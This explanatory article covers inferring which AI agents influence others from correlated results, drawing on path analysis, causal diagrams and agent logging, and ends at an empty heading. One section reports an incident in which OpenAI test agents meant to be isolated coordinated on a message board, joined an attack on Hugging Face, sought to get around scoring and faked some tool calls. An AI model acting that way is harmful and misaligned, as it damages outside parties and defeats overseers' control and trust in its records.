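# Inferring which AI agents influence which others from correlated outcomes

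## What a correlation between two agents can mean

When several AI agents train or work together, their results tend to rise and fall together. Inferring influence means working out, from records of those results, which agents changed what the others did. A correlation between agents A and B can arise when A affects B, when B affects A, when each affects the other, and when neither does. Geneticists, economists and sociologists faced this problem long before there were AI agents, and many of the methods that now apply to agents began in their fields.

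### Agents, outcomes and correlation

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI defines an agent as anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act in it through effectors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) narrows the term to software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment, for instance by fetching information from a website. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only those that can perform most tasks independently and plan towards broad goals. The textbook's wide definition is enough for questions of influence. It covers a game-playing program that learns by trial and error, a language model that discusses a maths problem with three others, and a bot that sets prices in an online shop.

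An outcome is the number that someone records for one agent in one round or run, such as a score, a return, a price or a stated estimate. A run is one complete episode of the group working together. Over many runs each agent accumulates a column of outcomes, and the correlation between two columns measures how closely they move together. It is the covariance of the two (the average product of their deviations from their own means) divided by the product of their standard deviations:

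ρ_AB = cov(A, B) / (σ_A σ_B)

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. If the relation is a straight line, a correlation of 0.6 means that in runs where agent A does one standard deviation better than its own average, agent B does on average 0.6 of a standard deviation better than its own. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so a correlation has no direction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this symmetry as ρ_xy = ρ_yx in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*.

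Correlations of 0.6 or more are common among language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Correlations this high can arise without any model reading another's forecasts.

### Why anyone wants the direction

One reason to infer influence is to assign credit. A team of agents often receives a single score, and whoever trains or pays for the team wants to know which members contributed to it. Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius (2021), in *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review training methods that address this with counterfactuals, which are estimates of what would have happened had one agent acted differently. Correlation with the team's score is a poor substitute, because the presence of an agent that joins only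 on easy tasks will correlate with success even if it contributes nothing.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems of language-model agents and had annotators mark the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. The best of their three automated methods, using the models of that time, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. The task is to find a cause. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a newer method, describes the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, so an agent may make mistakes in every failed run without ever making the decisive one.

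Two agents can give the same answer because one copied the other or because each worked it out independently. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the trace of a run in which four agents all answer 49 to a question about painting rooms. Two of them had seen only the question, and they reached 49 by different calculations (7 × 7 and 84 − 35). The third had also seen one of those two answers, and the fourth had seen that answer and the third agent's. A final agent then received four matching solutions. The trace is evidence of at most two independent derivations, because it doesn't show whether the other two agents would have reached 49 on their own.

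Even a shared wrong answer is weak evidence that one agent copied another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models agreed more often.

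If one agent steers a group, a unanimous vote may reflect only that agent's opinion. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues mixed models of different sizes in one discussion and found, across seven model families, that the group converged on the opinion of the model with the most parameters. The task had no correct answer, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the larger model's influence. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) instead links influence to an agent's confidence, how it communicates and how closely its opinion already matches the others'.

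If the pricing bots of two shops raise prices in the same week, one may be following the other, the two may have learned to coordinate on high prices, or a supplier they share may have become more expensive. A regulator would care a good deal about which of these happened.

### Influence, causal diagrams and identifiability

All of these questions concern what would happen if something were different, so the definition of influence must too. The influence of agent A on agent B is the change in B's outcome or behaviour that would follow if someone set A's to a different value. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) writes this intervention as do(A = a), which means replacing whatever normally determines A with the fixed value a and leaving the rest of the system alone. The influence is then the difference in B's average outcome between one setting of A and another.

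An experimenter could overwrite A's message with "the answer is 50" in a random half of the runs and count how often B then answers 50. Counting how often B answered 50 in past runs where A happened to say 50 measures something different, because the question itself may have made 50 look right to both agents. Pearl distinguishes correlation and regression, which are properties of the joint distribution of the recorded data, from influence and effect, which cannot be defined from that distribution. Every causal conclusion from observations therefore relies on at least one causal assumption that cannot be tested with those observations.

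Influence also differs from contact. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses one graph for which agents are exposed to which and another for which agents shape which. Because attention is limited, the influence graph contains only some of the links in the exposure graph. A log of who read whose messages therefore narrows down which agents could have directly influenced which, but it doesn't show how strong that influence was, if any.

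A causal diagram shows which outcomes may directly influence which others. Each outcome is a node, and an arrow runs from each possible cause to its effect. For example, the diagram "planner → coder" allows the planning agent's result to affect the coding agent's but rules out the reverse. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced such diagrams in the 1920s. As Pearl points out, the strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, because omitting an arrow means assuming that the direct influence is exactly zero, while drawing one means only that an influence may exist, of a size still to be estimated. A dashed double-headed arrow between two nodes means that something unrecorded may affect both, so omitting it means assuming that nothing unrecorded does.

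An agent's direct influence on another is the influence that passes through no other recorded agent, and its total influence is the sum over all routes. Suppose a planner affects a coder with strength 0.5, the coder affects a tester with strength 0.4, and the planner also affects the tester directly with strength 0.3. The planner's direct influence on the tester is 0.3, and its total influence is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The split between direct and indirect influence depends on which agents are recorded, so if the coder isn't logged, all 0.5 counts as direct.

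An influence is identifiable if the stated assumptions and the distribution of the recorded data determine its value. In Pearl's formulation, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data distribution must also give the influence the same value. A's influence on B meets this condition if A always acts before B and nothing else affects both. If the relation is also linear and the outcomes are in standard-deviation units, the influence equals their correlation. A single counterexample proves that an influence is not identifiable. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes how to construct one by building two models with the same observed distribution and showing that they respond differently to an intervention.

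### Four structures behind a correlation of 0.6

Suppose a research agent, A, gathers facts and a writing agent, B, turns them into a report. Each agent receives a score on every report, and over thousands of reports the two scores have a correlation of 0.6. Assume also that the scores, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a joint normal distribution, so the correlation fully determines that distribution. At least four explanations are consistent with these data.

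- A affects B. Good facts make good reports: B = 0.6 × A + noise.
- B affects A. The writer drafts first, and a clear draft tells the researcher what to look for: A = 0.6 × B + noise.
- Each affects the other. The two exchange drafts and notes until both settle: A = 1/3 × B + noise and B = 1/3 × A + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and equally large. (Feedback between the agents is the reason why 1/3 each way is enough to produce 0.6.)
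- A shared cause acts on both, say the easiness C of the topic, and neither agent affects the other: A = 0.775 × C + noise and B = 0.775 × C + noise. The correlation is the product of the two loadings, 0.775 × 0.775 ≈ 0.6.

With suitable amounts of noise, these four models generate the same data until somebody intervenes, after which their data differ. All values in the table are in standard deviations.

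| Structure | B's average when A happens to be 1 above its mean | Change in B if someone raises A by 1 | Change in A if someone raises B by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A affects B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B affects A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each affects the other | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shared cause only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A high score for the researcher predicts a high score for the writer under all four explanations, but the effect of improving the researcher depends on which explanation is true. An engineer who improves the research agent by one standard deviation, hoping for better reports, gains 0.6, a third, or nothing. Raising A alone cannot distinguish "B affects A" from "shared cause only", because B doesn't change in either case. Distinguishing them requires a second experiment that changes B.

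More runs would estimate the correlation more precisely, as 0.600, but would not rule out any of the four rows. Other explanations are also possible. If the unrecorded factors behind the two outcomes can correlate in the one-way model, as Pearl allows, the observed correlation is the sum of A's influence on B and the covariance of those factors. A value of 0.6 could be 0.9 − 0.3, or −0.2 + 0.8, in which case improving the researcher would make the reports slightly worse. An influence of 0.5 can also produce a correlation of zero if the covariance is −0.5. Wright recognized this in 1921. *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (Shipley, 2016) opens with a passage in which Wright calls a correlation "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence".

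The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated these possibilities as a principle, published in 1956. If two events are correlated, then either one causes the other or a third factor causes both, and in the latter case the correlation vanishes once the common cause is held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose two leads sometimes eat the same tainted food. Each falls ill on 17% of nights. Both fall ill on 7.3% of nights, where independence would give 2.9%, although neither infects the other. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88. So even when people understand a shared cause well, they can't be sure it was present on a particular occasion, which matters to anyone tracing a single failed run.

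The principle has disputed exceptions, and one kind is easy to create by accident when scoring agents. The principle covers only distinct events, and two agents' scores are not fully distinct if both include the team's reward. The scores will then correlate because they partly record the same thing, which requires no causal explanation.

Language models provide a clear example for the shared-cause row. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Across 15 models, two models' average errors on each question correlate at 0.827, or at 0.60 to 0.69 on measures that extreme questions distort less. Teammates' errors also correlate across questions. But once the mean for the question and run is subtracted, their remaining errors correlate at between −0.010 and +0.032, as independent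 sampling would imply. The error teammates share on each question therefore accounts for practically all of the correlation between them. The source of that shared error is less certain, though similar training text and the construction of the questions are both candidates. Mistakes in the answer key explain only a small part of it.

Choosing among the four rows requires more than the two columns of scores. One more variable may be enough. Suppose someone records how easy each topic was. If easiness fully explains the correlation, the correlation disappears among topics of equal easiness; if A affects B, it remains. A factor that reaches only the research agent, such as a private hint, also helps, because it can change the writer's score only through the researcher. Timing rules out some directions of influence, since a later answer cannot change an earlier one, but a shared cause that reaches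 one agent before the other can look like delayed influence. Intervention gives the last two columns of the table directly, but it disturbs the system. When none of these is available, the inference has to rest on assumptions. One is that no shared cause exists. Another is that the noise is not normally distributed, in which case the two directions of influence can produce different patterns in the data. All of these methods are harder to use on agents that are still learning, because the influence itself changes while the data are being collected.

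## Deciding what to measure and what to record

Two agents can show strong influence on each other by one measure and none by another, so an investigator has to choose what to measure before choosing a method. The investigator also has to decide what to record before the agents start running, because later analysis can rarely reconstruct which agent saw which message if nobody logged it.

### Influence on what

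One agent can influence another's action, return (the sum of the rewards it collects over a run), belief or success at a task. A pricing bot that cuts its price lowers a rival's profit even if the rival keeps its own price the same, and in that case the bot influences the rival's return but not its action. In a debate, an agent may lower another's confidence from 90% to 60% without changing the other's final answer, so it influences belief but not task success.

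*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) defines influence as the effect that other agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions) have on the decision problem one agent faces. In its example, a waiter who works with a cook may only need to know how long the food will take, not how the cook prepares it. Two cooks with different methods but the same timing therefore have the same influence on the waiter. If the measured outcome were instead the customers' opinion of the meal, the two cooks might differ a great deal.

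The choice of outcome also decides who gets credit. Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the state of an environment into separate quantities, such as an agent's position or whether a button is down, and measure influence on each one. For agent i's action a_i and quantity k, the measure is

I(Δs_k ; a_i | a_−i)

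One measure of influence is the mutual information between agent i's action and the change Δs_k in a quantity, given the other agents' actions a_−i. It measures how much knowing whether agent i took the action reduces uncertainty about the change. Mutual information is symmetric, so the direction of influence is inferred from the fact that the change follows the action. An action counts as influencing the quantity if the mutual information exceeds a threshold. When a team earns a reward because a button was pressed, the agent that pressed it gets the credit, and agents that were walking at the time get none. If the reward were for reaching a location, the walking agents would get the credit instead. The researchers tune the threshold by hand, so "no influence" means influence below a level they chose.

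Agents' own reports of who influenced them may be unreliable, although they are easier to collect. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents making risky decisions and found that their statements about responsibility had little to do with how they had compromised. The agents also moved towards their partners about as much as people do, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. Totals would have hidden that difference, which is a reason to record every round and not just the final result.

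### Direct or total, average or specific, actual or possible

Measuring total rather than direct influence can change how agents rank. In the previous section's example, the coder has more direct influence on the tester than the planner does (0.4 against 0.3), but the planner has more total influence (0.5 against 0.4). Total influence is the right measure for deciding which agent to improve, but direct influence is the right one for deciding which of the two messages to remove from the tester's prompt, because removing the planner's message leaves the planner's influence through the coder intact.

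Influence can also vary between situations. Suppose a reviewer's comments raise a coder's score by half a standard deviation on hard tasks and lower it by the same amount on easy ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average influence is zero, even though the reviewer affects every run. The average is enough to decide whether to keep the reviewer on all tasks, but explaining one failed run requires knowing the influence in that situation.

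Measuring influence in a specific situation requires different data from measuring average influence across situations. For a specific situation, an experimenter can reset a simulator to the same state many times and vary the agent's action. Many environments cannot be reset at will, so Han and colleagues let the state vary during random play and average over the situations that come up. Their method takes fewer resources, but it can miss an action that matters only in a rare state.

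Finally, an agent may have far more influence than it uses. Suppose two reviewers each send a yes-or-no verdict to a different agent. The safety reviewer answers "no" in one run out of 100, and its recipient always obeys. The style reviewer answers "no" in half of its runs, and its recipient obeys 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Assume the verdicts are unrelated to anything else that affects the recipients.

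| Reviewer | Influence exercised (bits) | Greatest possible influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.08 | 1 |
| Style | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The middle column is the mutual information between verdict and action at the frequencies with which the reviewers actually say "no". The last column is the maximum of that mutual information over all possible frequencies. The style reviewer has more influence on what usually happens, but a fault in the safety reviewer could do more damage. The total impact measurement, described in "Influence among agents that are still learning", applies the idea of maximum influence to returns. Past outcomes are a poor guide to this maximum because they contain few examples of agents using powers they rarely exercise.

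### From exposure to realized influence

When agents can influence each other only through messages, exposure limits which direct influences are possible. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* proposes a formula that calculates from exposure how much influence each source actually has, which it calls realized influence.

The calculation starts with an exposure matrix W, which has a row for each reader and a column for each source. The entry for reader i and source j adds up the messages that i received from j, giving older messages less weight and allowing for differences in quality. Dividing each row by its total makes W_ij the share of agent i's exposure that comes from agent j. The influence matrix B, which later sections try to estimate from outcomes, has the same layout, so B_ij is the direct influence of agent j on agent i.

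Next, each source receives a social power π_j, which is higher if influential agents read it:

πᵀ = ((1 − ζ)/n) 1ᵀ (I − ζW)⁻¹

Here n is the number of agents, 1 is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up readers, readers of readers and so on, multiplying by ζ at each further step, where 0 ≤ ζ < 1. If ζ = 0, all agents have equal power.

Exposure times power gives a score s_ij = W_ij π_j, and a softmax turns each reader's scores into shares of realized influence:

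C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β)

The parameter β is the attention width. If a reader's three sources have scores in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their shares of the reader's attention keep those proportions at β = 1. At β = 0.3 the shares become 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04, and at β = 0.1 the top source gets more than 99%. As β grows large, all three shares approach one third.

In the model, each agent's next belief mixes its own starting belief with the average of the others' beliefs, weighted by C. The group's final estimate is then a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs, with weights q_i that sum to 1. If the agents start with independent errors of equal variance s², the variance of the group's error is s²/N_eff, where

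N_eff = 1 / Σ_i q_i²

is the effective sample size. Equal weights among 24 agents give 24, while two agents with half the weight each give 2.

Suppose one agent is the top source for all the others and has a single top source of its own. The paper proves that once attention is narrow enough, the long-run effective sample size is at most 8, however many agents take part. In this situation, which the paper calls herding, a thousand agents pool no more information than eight independent ones would.

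Wide attention helps only if the network is balanced. When connected agents always read each other, N_eff approaches (Σ d_i)² / Σ d_i² as β grows, where d_i is the number of sources agent i reads. This limit equals the number of agents only if they all read the same number of sources. If 23 agents exchange messages only with one central agent, the limit is 46²/552 ≈ 3.8, even though 24 agents contribute.

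Experiments with small language models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In HiddenBench, 24 agents had to pool different clues, but the researchers fixed the central agent on a wrong answer and made it ignore the others. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Werewolf, where 16 agents try to identify a hidden liar, it raised accuracy by 0.61. Narrow attention did little harm once the researchers removed the dominant wrong source.

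However, the attention width in these tests is a setting in the program that runs the discussion, not a property of the language models. The program calculates C, adds sources to each reader's prompt from the largest share down until they cover 90% of the total, and withholds the rest. The reader in the example above would see all three sources at width 1, two at 0.3 and one at 0.1. The operator therefore sets the influence by controlling which sources each reader sees. The results are good evidence that agents shown only a confident, wrong leader will follow it, but they don't reveal how a model divides its attention among messages it has received.

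The matrix C comes from message records, a formula and chosen values of ζ and β. The calculation doesn't use any agent's success or failure, so using C as an estimate of B would assume the answer. The model's predictions about whole groups have some support. In a simpler estimation task, regressing the groups' actual estimates on the predicted ones gave a slope of 0.88, and the predictions explained 74% of the variance. But many different influence matrices produce the same group average, so this agreement doesn't confirm the individual entries.

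### Correlations made by the scoring rule

Two agents' scores can correlate perfectly because of how the scores are defined. Oliehoek and colleagues distinguish games in which each agent i has its own reward function R_i from cooperative problems in which all agents share one, so R_i = R_j for every pair. In the cooperative case, two agents get identical returns in every run, even if one of them does nothing, so their returns have a correlation of +1 as long as they vary across runs.

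In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss (R_B = −R_A), so the correlation between their outcomes is −1. This is true of chess, where each move affects the opponent's options, and of a coin toss that decides who pays whom.

With more than two agents the effect is weaker but harder to notice. If n agents' scores always add up to the same total and have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations ρ, the variance of the total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = 0, which gives

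ρ = −1/(n − 1)

Ranking agents against each other fixes the total of their scores, and so does subtracting the group's average from every score. With a fixed total, five agents that never interact would show correlations of −0.25, so a leaderboard can make them look like rivals.

Many reward rules mix individual and shared parts. In a search problem that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, robots look for an object in a house. Each robot loses reward for its own movements, and all receive a reward when one of them finds the object. If all the parts are independent, each individual part has variance 1, and the shared part has variance v, the correlation between two agents' scores is v/(1 + v). A shared part with variance 1.5 gives a correlation of 0.6, the same as four different causal structures produced in the previous section.

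The log needs to contain each agent's own costs, actions, answers and subtask results, recorded before anyone adds a team bonus, ranks the agents or subtracts an average. Dividing the team's reward among the agents afterwards can't replace these records, because any rule for dividing it depends on an assumption about who contributed what.

### The record to keep

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, lists model calls, tool use and messages between agents among the things that agent logs must capture but conventional software logs don't. Anyone trying to infer influence also needs to know what differed between agents and between runs.

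| Item | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Each agent's own outcomes | Correlations that don't simply reproduce the reward rule |
| Private inputs, such as a hint or document given to one agent only | Tracing a change that starts in one agent and can reach the others only through it, even when influence runs both ways |
| Task identity | Comparing agents on the same task, so that easy and hard tasks don't create a correlation |
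| Base model, version and full prompt | Checking whether agents behave alike because they share a model or instructions |
| Exposure log | Ruling out direct influence between agents that had no contact |
| Time stamps | Ruling out influence of later events on earlier ones, and measuring delays |
| Run identifier | Grouping agents that worked together, since the run and not the agent is the unit that repeats independently |

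The exposure log should record what entered each agent's prompt, since a program may shorten or withhold a message after it is sent. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* stores five fields per message: sender, recipients, text, the sender's declared belief and the time. These fields are enough to compute exposure, but they don't include the task, the base model or any private input, so an investigator couldn't use them to rule out a shared cause when two agents' beliefs converge.

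Small differences in prompts are worth recording too. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, a simple persona systematically shifted the agents' risk-taking. Two agents may therefore both be cautious because they were given the same persona, without either having influenced the other.

It also helps to have each agent commit to an answer before it reads anyone else's. In the room-painting example of the previous section, these answers would have shown whether the third and fourth agents could reach 49 by themselves. This takes an extra model call per agent, and committing to an answer may make an agent slower to change its mind. To check for this effect, the operator can collect first answers in a random half of the runs and compare the two halves.

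### The message log from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, a more detailed record than most groups of interacting agents have left.

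The investigators could sometimes tell copying from independent invention because they could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one. In its reasoning, it described a new convention that would avoid the crowded main list, and METR believes it had the idea independently. Later, an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox minutes after its creation, referred to "this new convention" in its reasoning and made its own. The contact, timing and reasoning all point to copying in this case. The reasoning is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, but it is still the agent's own account.

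The log also contains an agent that two measures of influence would rank differently. This coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. It would rank near the top on a measure of influence over what agents worked on, but lower on a measure of who led others to attack Hugging Face, because it was not a primary coordinator of the attack.

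For most of the agents that joined, we cannot tell from the log who persuaded whom. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a breakthrough, and at least one agent's reasoning shows that it switched projects in response to the news. The news probably moved many others as well. But about 95% of the agents ran the same model, and many had impossible tasks and wanted to get around the scoring system. Agents this similar could have made the same decision from the same facts, no matter which agent posted them. There were also few non-participants for comparison because so many agents joined, and the incident was a single run.

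It is just as hard to tell how much depended on the agent that founded the board. Every message on it came after that agent's first post, which suggests that its total influence was enormous. But other agents had already been using a different message board for about five hours, and agents might have gathered there instead if the founder had never posted. A log of what happened cannot show whether they would have.

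Even this record had gaps and errors. The transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests. One agent also admitted to accidentally posting on the board under another's name, so the names there were not fully reliable. A logging system that the agents cannot alter and that adds the sender and time automatically would make this kind of error much less likely.

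## Path models for influence that runs one way

Path analysis calculates how strongly each variable in a causal diagram affects the others when influence runs in one direction only. Its inventor, Sewall Wright, first used the idea in 1918 on the bone sizes of rabbits, and he described the method in full in his 1921 paper "Correlation and Causation". The calculation starts from a table of correlations in the data and a diagram of which variables can affect which others. The diagram has to come from a source other than the data.

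*Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) works through an early application to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Wright assumed that an animal's pattern depends on its heredity (with strength h), on the environment that littermates share before birth (e) and on irregularities in development (d). In this model, littermates resemble each other because they share a father, a mother and that environment. Mendel's laws determine how much of a parent's heredity reaches each offspring, so under random mating the correlation between littermates should be h²/2 + e². With enough equations of this kind, Wright could solve for the unknowns. In a randomly mated group, he attributed 42.2% of the variation in pattern to heredity and 57.5% to development, which leaves 0.3% for the shared environment.

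### One equation per agent

Take the research agent A and the writing agent B from the first section, and add an agent C that condenses B's report into a one-page briefing without ever seeing A's notes. Each agent receives its own score on each of several thousand topics. Suppose that A affects B with strength 0.6 and B affects C with strength 0.5, so the diagram is A → B → C. It stands for three equations:

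A = e_A

B = 0.6 A + e_B

C = 0.5 B + e_C

Each score is measured in standard deviations from its mean, so its variance is 1. The e terms, or residuals, contain everything else that affects a score, such as luck or a badly formatted source. B's residual must therefore have variance 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and C's must have variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. In the influence matrix, the entry for A's influence on B is 0.6, the entry for B's influence on C is 0.5, and all other entries are zero.

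The numbers 0.6 and 0.5 are path coefficients. A path coefficient is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that follows when one direct cause rises by one standard deviation and the other direct causes stay the same. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022) gives the conversion from an ordinary regression slope β:

p = β × σ_cause / σ_effect

If one extra point for A raises B's score by two points, and the standard deviations are 3 for A and 10 for B, the path coefficient is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6. If A later becomes more consistent and its standard deviation falls to 1.5, the coefficient drops to about 0.35, even though each extra point for A still raises B's score by two. Raw slopes are therefore better for comparing two teams. Wright made the same point about populations in 1931.

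The method makes several assumptions, most of them listed in Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis*. It assumes that relations are linear and additive, which is false if a reviewer's comments help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones, or if good agents often reach the maximum score. It also assumes that influence does not run in a loop, though the section "When agents influence each other" drops this assumption. The residuals must be independent of one another, so nothing unrecorded may affect two agents at once. The section "When a shared cause makes agents move together" covers cases where something does. Finally, the method assumes that the recorded scores have no measurement error.

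### From coefficients to correlations

Wright's tracing rules turn a diagram into predicted correlations. Each permitted route between two agents contributes the product of the coefficients along it, and the predicted correlation is the sum of these contributions. *The Method of Path Coefficients* (Wright, 1934) gives the main restriction, which is that a route may go backward along arrows and then forward, but never forward and then backward. A route also may not pass through the same agent twice, and it may use at most one double-headed arrow, which represents a correlation the diagram doesn't explain.

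The restriction on direction allows routes through a shared cause and excludes routes through a shared effect. Going backward from an agent leads to its causes, and going forward from a cause leads to other things it affects, so both ends of the route share that cause. Going forward and then backward leads through a shared effect, and two agents that both affect a third need not resemble each other.

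In the chain, A and B correlate at 0.6 and B and C at 0.5. The only route from A to C runs forward through B, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Algebra gives the same answer. For standardized scores, the correlation is the average product, so

ρ_AC = average of A × (0.5 B + e_C) = 0.5 × ρ_AB + 0 = 0.30

The zero comes from assuming that C's residual is uncorrelated with A. If topic easiness affected both, the value would no longer be zero and the rule would fail.

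In a model with more arrows, two agents can be correlated partly through routes that carry no influence from one to the other. In the first section's example, a planner affects a coder (0.5), the coder affects a tester (0.4), and the planner also affects the tester directly (0.3). The coder is connected to the tester by a direct route (0.4) and by a route that goes back to the planner and then forward to the tester (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). Their correlation is 0.55, but improving the coder by one standard deviation improves the tester by only 0.4 standard deviations, because only the direct route runs forward all the way. One agent's total influence on another is the sum of the values of all such forward routes.

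### From correlations to coefficients

In practice an investigator has the correlations and wants the coefficients. Suppose the diagram allows A to affect C directly as well as through B. The tracing rules then give two equations for C's coefficients:

ρ_AC = p_CA + p_CB ρ_AB, so 0.30 = p_CA + 0.6 p_CB

ρ_BC = p_CB + p_CA ρ_AB, so 0.50 = p_CB + 0.6 p_CA

The solution is

p_CB = (0.50 − 0.30 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5

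p_CA = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

Regressing C on A and B is the same calculation, and regressing B on A alone gives the remaining coefficient, 0.6. A's influence on C therefore has a direct part of 0 and an indirect part of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If A and C had correlated at 0.45 instead, the direct part would have been 0.23 and the indirect part 0.22.

Errors in the scores can make one agent appear to influence another directly when it doesn't. Suppose a language model grades B's reports, and a fifth of the variance in its grades is noise unrelated to the reports' quality. In the chain, B's recorded correlations with A and C shrink to 0.54 and 0.45, while A and C still correlate at 0.30. The regression now estimates A's direct influence on C at 0.08, because B's noisy grades no longer account for all of the influence that passes through B. An exposure log showing that C never saw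 A's notes would reveal the mistake.

Regression recovers path coefficients only if it follows the right diagram. Wright gave an example in *Statistical Methods in Biology*, using data the psychologist Barbara Burks collected on the IQs of about 100 children living with their own parents and 200 adopted children. A regression of the child's IQ on the parents' IQ and the quality of the home gave the home a coefficient of +0.35 for adopted children and −0.13 for the others. If these coefficients were causal, a better home would raise the IQ of adopted children and lower that of the others. Wright accepted both regressions as prediction formulas but refused to interpret either one biologically.

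Wright's own diagram treated the child's heredity and home as causes and the parents' IQ only as something correlated with them. For the adopted children, this gave the home a coefficient of 0.29. For the other group, he had five unknowns and four equations, so there was no unique solution until he took a fifth equation from the data on adopted children. Wright counted this as an advantage of the method, since it showed that those data alone were not enough to answer the question. The result still depended on his diagram's assumption, which the data could not confirm, that everything except the measured home environment was due to heredity.

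### Three diagrams with the same correlations

Reverse both arrows of the chain, so that C affects B with strength 0.5 and B affects A with strength 0.6. The tracing rules again give correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30. They do so a third time if B affects both A and C, since the route from A back to B and forward to C contributes 0.6 × 0.5. The three diagrams differ only when someone intervenes:

| Diagram | If someone raises A by 1 | If someone raises B by 1 | If someone raises C by 1 |
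|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B +0.6, C +0.3 | C +0.5 | No change in A or B |
| A ← B ← C | No change in B or C | A +0.6 | B +0.5, A +0.3 |
| A ← B → C | No change in B or C | A +0.6, C +0.5 | No change in A or B |

They also agree on what happens when B stays fixed. The partial correlation of A and C given B measures how closely A and C move together among runs in which B has the same score:

ρ_AC·B = (ρ_AC − ρ_AB ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_BC²))

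In all three cases the numerator is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, so once we know how good the report was, the quality of the research no longer helps us predict the quality of the briefing.

Diagrams that imply the same independences, with and without other variables held fixed, form an equivalence class. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) uses these same three structures as its example. If relations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, observations cannot distinguish the members of a class, however many runs there are. Time stamps can distinguish them. If A always finishes before B starts, B cannot affect A, so only A → B → C remains, and the direction between B and C is settled too.

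Adding arrows makes it harder to infer the causal order from correlations. With three agents and an arrow between every pair, there are six possible causal orders, and each fits any possible table of three correlations exactly. With five agents, there are 120 such orders.

### Two agents that affect a third

The remaining way to connect A and C through B can be told apart from the other three. Suppose C is now a second research agent, working independently of A, and the writer B uses notes from both. The diagram is A → B ← C, and each arrow has strength 0.5. B is a collider, which is an agent where two arrows meet. The only route from A to C runs forward into B and then backward, which the tracing rules forbid, so A and C are uncorrelated.

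Holding B fixed creates a correlation between them:

ρ_AC·B = (0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.75 × 0.75) = −0.25 / 0.75 ≈ −0.33

If a report turned out well although A's notes were poor, C's notes were probably good. Among reports of equal quality, one researcher's notes therefore tend to be worse when the other's are better. An investigator who adjusts for B as a precaution will find an apparent influence between A and C, even if they have never exchanged a message.

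Selecting runs can have a similar effect without any adjustment. If the log keeps only the reports that scored above average, A and C correlate at −0.19, assuming normally distributed scores. Archives of failed runs, which people often collect to find out which agent was responsible, carry the same risk. Whether to adjust for an agent depends on its place in the diagram. In a chain, holding B fixed correctly shows that A has no direct influence on C, but also hides A's total influence of 0.30.

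### Searching for the diagram automatically

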